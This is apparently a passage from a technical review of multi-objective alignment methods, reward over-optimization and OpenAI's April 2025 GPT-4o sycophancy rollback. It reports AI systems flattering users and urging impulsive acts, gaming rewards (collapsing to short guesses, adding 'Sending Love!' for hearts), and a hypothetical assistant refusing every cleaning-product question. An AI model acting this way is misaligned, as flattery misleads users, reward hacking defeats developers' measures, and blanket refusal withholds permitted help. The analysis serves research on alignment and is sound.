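Suppose a model has only two parameters, with a helpfulness gradient of (2, 0) and a safety gradient of (−1, 1). A weighted sum with weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety gives the direction (0.8, 0.4). The dot product of this direction with each gradient is the rate at which that objective changes, +1.6 for helpfulness and −0.4 for safety. MGDA sets the weights to 0.4 and 0.6 instead, which gives the direction (0.2, 0.6) and improves both objectives at a rate of 0.4.

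Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that this equal progress is also a drawback. The shortest vector depends mostly on the smallest gradient. If safety is nearly as good as it can get and its gradient shrinks to (−0.1, 0.1), MGDA improves both objectives at a rate of only 0.009, even though helpfulness could still improve a lot. In Lu and Jiang's test on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, MGDA's accuracy fell 0.42 from its peak, the largest drop of any method. Clarity and conciseness were easier to satisfy than accuracy, so their gradients may have shrunk first and dominated the update. PAMA solves a similar shortest-vector problem with rewards instead of gradients, and failed to learn the task on either base model.

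MGDA also ignores how much people care about each objective. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) starts from an average of the gradients, g₀, and looks nearby for the direction that is best for whichever objective gains least:

maximise over d the smallest of g₁ · d, …, g_m · d, with ‖ d − g₀ ‖ ≤ c · ‖ g₀ ‖

The constant c limits how far the update can move from g₀. In the two-parameter example, with the 60% weighted average as g₀ and c = 0.4, the result is about (0.55, 0.65).

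| Update | Change in helpfulness | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 60% on helpfulness | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| MGDA | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Conflict-averse, c = 0.4 | +1.09 | +0.11 |

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, applied this idea to DPO losses in a method called RACO. They found that CAGrad could overcorrect towards an objective with a low weight, so RACO caps each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the user gave it. In their small example, the first objective has a weight of 0.05, but CAGrad gives it 0.69 of the correction. After 100 steps, the weighted loss (lower is better) is 0.27 with CAGrad and 0.22 with RACO. An ordinary weighted sum reaches 0.20, but with a much worse result on the first objective. The cap therefore brings the update back towards the weighted sum.

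### When no shared improvement remains

All these methods aim for a Pareto-stationary (or Pareto-critical) point, where no small change to the parameters would improve every objective at once. Policies on the Pareto front normally have this property, but many bad policies have it too.

The simplest case is a policy that has already maximised one objective. If the assistant refuses every question about cleaning products, its safety score can't rise, so no change can improve both safety and helpfulness. MGDA would put all its weight on the safety gradient, which is zero, and stop. That policy is on the Pareto front, but training can also stall at one that isn't. A policy that almost always gives the rambling paragraph scores (0, 0), and each of the other three answers dominates it. Because the policy rarely samples those answers, both gradients are almost zero and training barely changes it.

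Chen and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, any point where RACO's training settles is a critical point of the weighted loss, and hence Pareto-critical. Ordinary training on the weighted loss also settles at critical points, so the theorem doesn't show that RACO ends up anywhere better. With c = 0.4, the bound on how quickly RACO converges is 19% looser than with no correction. They also prove that, with two objectives, the cap keeps the guaranteed decrease in weighted loss per step at least as large as CAGrad's. The proofs assume exact gradients instead of estimates from small batches, and Chen and colleagues note that the proofs imply neither global Pareto optimality nor good results on new data.

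### How well RACO and GAPO worked

The case for RACO therefore rests on its experiments. Chen and colleagues prepared about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. In 60% of the pairs, people preferred the longer summary, so the two labels conflicted. The baselines included a plain weighted sum of DPO losses, which is RACO without the correction. With unequal weights, this method generally improved the favoured objective at the other's expense, while RACO improved both. RACO also had the best front on both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

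The score for each held-out pair is σ of the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred summary and the other one. When the labels conflict, the scores for quality and conciseness add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls. Any gain on both objectives must therefore come from pairs on which the labels agree. RACO seems to have learned more from those pairs, which is useful, but it can't have found a compromise within the conflicting ones.

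A second set of tests used BeaverTails, with other models scoring the generated answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. RACO again had better fronts overall. When harmlessness had a high weight, its answers were slightly less harmless than the alternatives and much more helpful. When GPT-5.1 compared the answers, instructed to put harmlessness first, RACO's win rate ranged from under 45% to over 75%, depending on the model, the weights and the competing method. These percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts with ties counting as half, which would give each a standard error of about 5 points. Chen and colleagues also tuned c separately for each group of models, using values from 0.4 to 0.8.

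GAPO, the method from Li and colleagues, divides each gradient by its length before applying MGDA, so a small gradient no longer dominates. The shortest weighted average of two gradients of equal length is their midpoint, so with two objectives, the basic form of GAPO averages the normalized gradients. On Mistral-7B it scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, compared with 7.34 and 5.94 for MGDA and 5.02 and 1.83 for Safe RLHF. Those scores come from the same reward models that guided the training. To save memory, GAPO calculates its weights from the gradients of the last layer only, so the update is not guaranteed to help both objectives across the whole network.

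A version of GAPO with user weights takes a weighted sum of the normalized gradients and does nothing else to avoid conflict. It did better than MORLHF when the weights were 40% and 60%, and slightly worse when they were 20% and 80%. Much of GAPO's benefit may therefore come from putting the objectives on the same scale.

### Interference without visible gradient conflict

Lu and Jiang also measured the angles between the gradients of different objectives on three models. The cosines were mostly zero or positive and moved towards zero during training. They conclude that interference can arise without strong gradient conflict, which seems to contradict papers that treat such conflict as the main obstacle.

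But cosines near zero are weak evidence. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and unrelated noise vectors in a space with billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other. If such noise made up 99% of each gradient's squared length, a true cosine of −0.8 would appear as −0.008. Lu and Jiang's covariance measurements support their argument better, because the covariances were also positive on almost every MATH-500 prompt while accuracy fell.

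The studies also differ in nearly every other respect.

| Study | Training | Objectives | Models | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | DPO on fixed pairs | Quality against conciseness or faithfulness; helpfulness against harmlessness | Instruction-tuned and base models, 4 to 8 billion parameters | Final scores at several weights |
| Li and colleagues | PPO with learned rewards | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Mistral-7B | Final scores |
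| Lu and Jiang | REINFORCE and GRPO, mostly with rewards that a program computes | Accuracy, clarity and conciseness, among others | Nine models, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Fall from the peak during training |

In the Reddit data, more than half of the pairs have opposite labels, so the gradients conflict from the first step and RACO can correct the conflict. Most maths problems have a response that is correct, clear and reasonably short, so all three rewards can rise together for a while. Accuracy then falls, probably because the model starts to write less even on problems that need longer responses. A method that looks for opposing gradients may find little to correct in such a run.

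The two findings are therefore compatible. Handling gradient conflict appears to give better trade-offs when the training pairs themselves disagree, though the size of the gain is uncertain. There is much less reason to expect it to prevent the decline on MATH-500, which MGDA made worse. But RACO and GAPO try to fix a known weakness in MGDA, and Lu and Jiang tested neither. Running both on MATH-500, with a fixed length limit in place of the moving average, would show how much of the interference comes from how the update combines the objectives and how much from the reward for brevity.

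## GPT-4o in April 2025: an added reward signal weakens the others

In the MATH-500 experiments, small research models became less accurate while their combined reward rose. OpenAI suspects that something similar happened in April 2025 to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. An update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what would please them instead of what was accurate or good for them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

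### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests many small changes to training separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model. The April update combined changes to how training used user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also mentions adjustments to the model's default personality meant to make it feel more intuitive.

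OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

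Before launch, offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small share of users who got the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

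### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI was in a position to know the dates, the test results and that it had added a new reward, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" is that each change "may have played a part" once they were combined. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory increases it generally.

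Neither account says what the primary reward measured, how much weight each reward had, or what happened when OpenAI trained the model without the thumbs signal. The first account presents thumbs feedback as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second says this update introduced an additional reward based on it. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback in another way, such as to choose training data.

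The thumbs reward is therefore a plausible cause, but OpenAI published no experiment that isolates it.

### How a new reward can weaken an old one

An added reward can weaken the others even if developers leave their weights alone. Suppose training stops once the policy has moved a fixed KL divergence D from its starting point. For small steps, the covariance rule from the MATH-500 study gives the rise in a reward r when training on a combined score s:

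rise in r ≈ √(2D) · (standard deviation of r) · (correlation of r with s)

If r is the only reward, its correlation with the total reward is 1. If developers add an unrelated reward with the same spread and weight, that correlation falls to 0.71, so r rises 29% less for the same movement. If the two rewards instead have a correlation of −0.3, r rises 41% less.

This loss depends on a fixed limit on how far the policy can move. If developers penalize KL divergence instead of capping it, the policy can move further, and adding a second, independent reward doesn't reduce the gain on the first. Two rewards that favour different answers still conflict. OpenAI hasn't said which of these situations applied to GPT-4o.

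### A useful signal that reverses a ranking

A hypothetical example shows how a sensible new reward can do harm. Someone asks a model whether to quit their job and open a shop. The model could give a frank answer, that the rent would exceed the likely profit; a vague answer, with general points about running a business; or a flattering answer, that the plan is brilliant and the person should go ahead.

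| Answer | Share before training | Real quality | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 50% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Vague | 45% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 5% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The main reward scores the flattering answer far too high, but it still ranks the frank answer first. The thumbs reward has a correlation of 0.67 with real quality across the answers that the model gives before training, mostly because people dislike vague answers. But the weighted sum of the two rewards ranks the flattering answer first whenever the weight on thumbs is more than two thirds of the weight on the main reward.

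*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with a single flawed reward, which can track quality among a model's usual answers and still give its highest score to a rare bad one.

The damage depends on how hard training pushes. Here are the best policies for the sum of the two rewards at different prices β on KL divergence:

| β | Frank | Flattering | Average combined reward | Average quality |
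|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 69% | 8% | 1.18 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 14% | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 79% | 21% | 1.42 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 58% | 42% | 1.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 6% | 94% | 1.49 | 0.24 |

At first, quality improves because training removes the vague answers. Once they are gone, training can raise the combined reward further only by replacing frank answers with flattering ones. With the main reward alone, lowering β to 0.02 would be harmless, because the policy would almost always give the frank answer.

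An A/B test may not catch this, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model trained to earn approval tends to do well on all three. In the example, the average thumbs reward rises from 0.39 before training to 0.88 at β = 0.02, where quality is lowest.

### Over-optimization of a single reward

The rise and fall in quality is over-optimization, which researchers first measured carefully with one reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges, whose judgements are expensive to collect. They treated this model's "gold" scores as the truth and used them to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on 90% of the comparisons and optimized policies for the smaller models' scores.

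The gold score rose and then fell as training continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

R = d · (a − b · log d)

Quality peaks where the slope is zero, at d = e^(a/b − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a, so optimization could go further before quality fell. For instance, with a = 1, reducing b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from about d = 4.5 to about d = 10.3.

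Gao and colleagues also report results on two common remedies. The KL penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given distance was no better. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. More comparison data helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve for DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model.

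In the gold model experiments, the labels are correct by definition, and the only error is in how well the smaller model predicts them. Gao and colleagues note that labels can also differ from what people really want. This is the most important problem for thumbs feedback, because a network that predicted every thumbs-up perfectly would still reward flattery if people click thumbs-up on flattering answers. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers often retrain reward models on fresh feedback, which slows over-optimization with diminishing returns. Fresh thumbs data would correct the network's prediction errors but have the same bias towards flattery.

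### Where to stop with two rewards

With one reward, developers can in principle find the peak and stop training there. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied what happens with two rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024, first released in 2023). They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text metrics in place of human judgement.

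They first trained on each reward separately and recorded the score at which the evaluation metric peaked. They then fitted a surface to the data from all the runs to show how the evaluation metric varied with the two rewards together. The best combination differed from the pair of scores recorded separately, so the safe stopping point for one reward depended on the other.

The same thing happens in the shop example. Quality peaks at an average thumbs reward of about 0.57 when training uses only that reward, and at about 0.63 when training also uses the main reward. The peak is higher with both because the main reward removes vague answers without adding as many flattering ones. A limit that developers found for the thumbs reward alone would therefore be wrong for the combination.

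Moskovitz and colleagues then gave each reward a target and trained the policy to reach the targets while staying as close as possible to the starting model. Each reward had a Lagrange multiplier, like the one Safe RLHF uses for harm. In the best version, a multiplier could become negative, so training pushed a reward back down when it overshot its target. This version did better than PPO with fixed weights and stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, as did targets taken from the separate peaks.

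For the shop question, targets of 0.8 for the main reward and 0.6 for thumbs would work, since only a policy that always gives the frank answer meets both. But developers would have to know that 0.6 is the right target. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every version of their method needs some access to the true objective. OpenAI could not have set a target this way without a measure of sycophancy, which its launch process lacked. Their experiments also covered only one small model and two rewards, so it's unclear how easy it would be to find the right targets for a system with many rewards.

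### Meta's experiment with love reactions

The closest published experiment to the GPT-4o update comes from Meta. People can react to the Meta AI chatbot's replies with a heart emoji, but only about 0.1% of replies receive one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive a heart, and added it to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety.

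Researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and set the weight on love reactions to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3, compared with the version that had no love reward.

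Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on love reactions rose, and safety scores fell by a similar amount at both weights. Han and colleagues explain that more optimization for love leaves less for the other two rewards, and OpenAI suspects something similar happened to its primary reward. They also found that love and helpfulness were positively correlated in general, so training on two positively correlated rewards doesn't guarantee that both will rise. Their summary says the new models maintained helpfulness and safety, which is too generous given these declines, though helpfulness fell only slightly at the lower weight.

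The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the researchers weighted the love reward too heavily, the model ended replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" to collect hearts. The reward model also sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped. A bubbly tone isn't the same as sycophancy, but the experiment changes only the weight on user feedback and measures the effect on the other rewards, which OpenAI's accounts don't do.

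After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This makes sense if flattery pleases people at first and disappoints them later. But it may be hard to do. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, are much harder to predict from individual replies. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI justifies using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data by arguing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That would support using thumbs-down alone, but people can also click it because they dislike a frank answer.

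### Why a small weight may not be safe

One precaution is to give any new reward a small weight. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested this with synthetic rewards in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on maths problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for answers under 200 tokens. They reported how often at least one of four answers was correct.

| Training | At least one correct | Average length in tokens |
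|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

With a 10% weight on brevity, the model still collapsed into guessing. GRPO's normalization helps explain this. Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers to a hard problem, and four of them are short. The short answers get advantages of +0.94 and the long ones −0.94, whether the weight on brevity is 0.5 or 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. So even a tiny weight gives brevity full influence on problems the model can't yet solve. In another test, a 10% weight on a reward for negative final answers was safe for Qwen3-4B but ruined the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

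An adaptation of Moskovitz and colleagues' limits also failed, at 22.2%. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked much better, as in the GDPO experiments. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which format and length rewards raised the total reward while accuracy dropped.

These results don't directly apply to GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't said which algorithm it used, and it would need a reliable measure of honesty to count thumbs-ups only for honest answers.

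### A failure of rewards or a failure of testing

The incident also looks like a failure of testing and judgement. OpenAI often changes training signals, and some combinations will go wrong. On this view, the mistakes were launching a model without testing for sycophancy and trusting A/B results over the experts' doubts. OpenAI's remedies mostly address these mistakes. It promised to test for sycophancy before launches, let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. Neither account says whether later models kept the thumbs reward.

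The combination of rewards may explain why the model became more sycophantic, and the testing explains why OpenAI released it anyway. A test for sycophancy could have stopped the launch regardless of what caused the change.

The rewards are not the only possible cause. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), tuning models for warmth raised their rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original prompts and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief. OpenAI's adjustments to the model's personality could have had a similar effect, even without a thumbs reward.

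Sycophancy can also come from earlier stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it after every stage in three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Three benchmarks tested whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, repeats the user's opinions, or protects the user's self-image. After supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers, every sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

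Some changes were much larger than the averages. Tülu 3's score on the opinion benchmark rose from 84.8% to 92.0% during preference training. OLMo 3's rose by only 2.2 points at that stage, but by another 11.7 during the reinforcement learning that followed. Human preferences are unlikely to explain that later increase, because programs check the answers during that stage.

None of these models were trained with thumbs feedback as a reward, so the study can't rule out OpenAI's explanation. It also measures a model's total sycophancy, whereas OpenAI was explaining an increase from one version of GPT-4o to the next. But each GPT-4o update repeated the later stages of training, and this one included fresher data, so the example answers could have started the increase before any reward had an effect.

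OpenAI could separate these causes by retraining the April model with one change removed at a time and measuring sycophancy after each stage. If removing the thumbs reward brought sycophancy back to its earlier level, and adding only that reward to the previous recipe raised it, the reward would be the main cause. If the thumbs reward and the other changes had little effect separately but a large one together, OpenAI would be right that the combination mattered. If sycophancy had already risen after supervised fine-tuning, the example data would be a more likely cause. Knowing how the primary reward scored the new model's flattering answers would also help. If it scored them below the frank ones, other rewards probably outweighed it, but if it scored them just as high, it had never been much of a safeguard.

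To judge its pre-launch testing, OpenAI could run its new sycophancy tests on the withdrawn model and on the updates before it. If the April model scores clearly worse than the earlier ones, running these tests before the launch would probably have prevented it. If the earlier models score almost as badly, the problem predates the thumbs reward, and users may have noticed it only when it became extreme.
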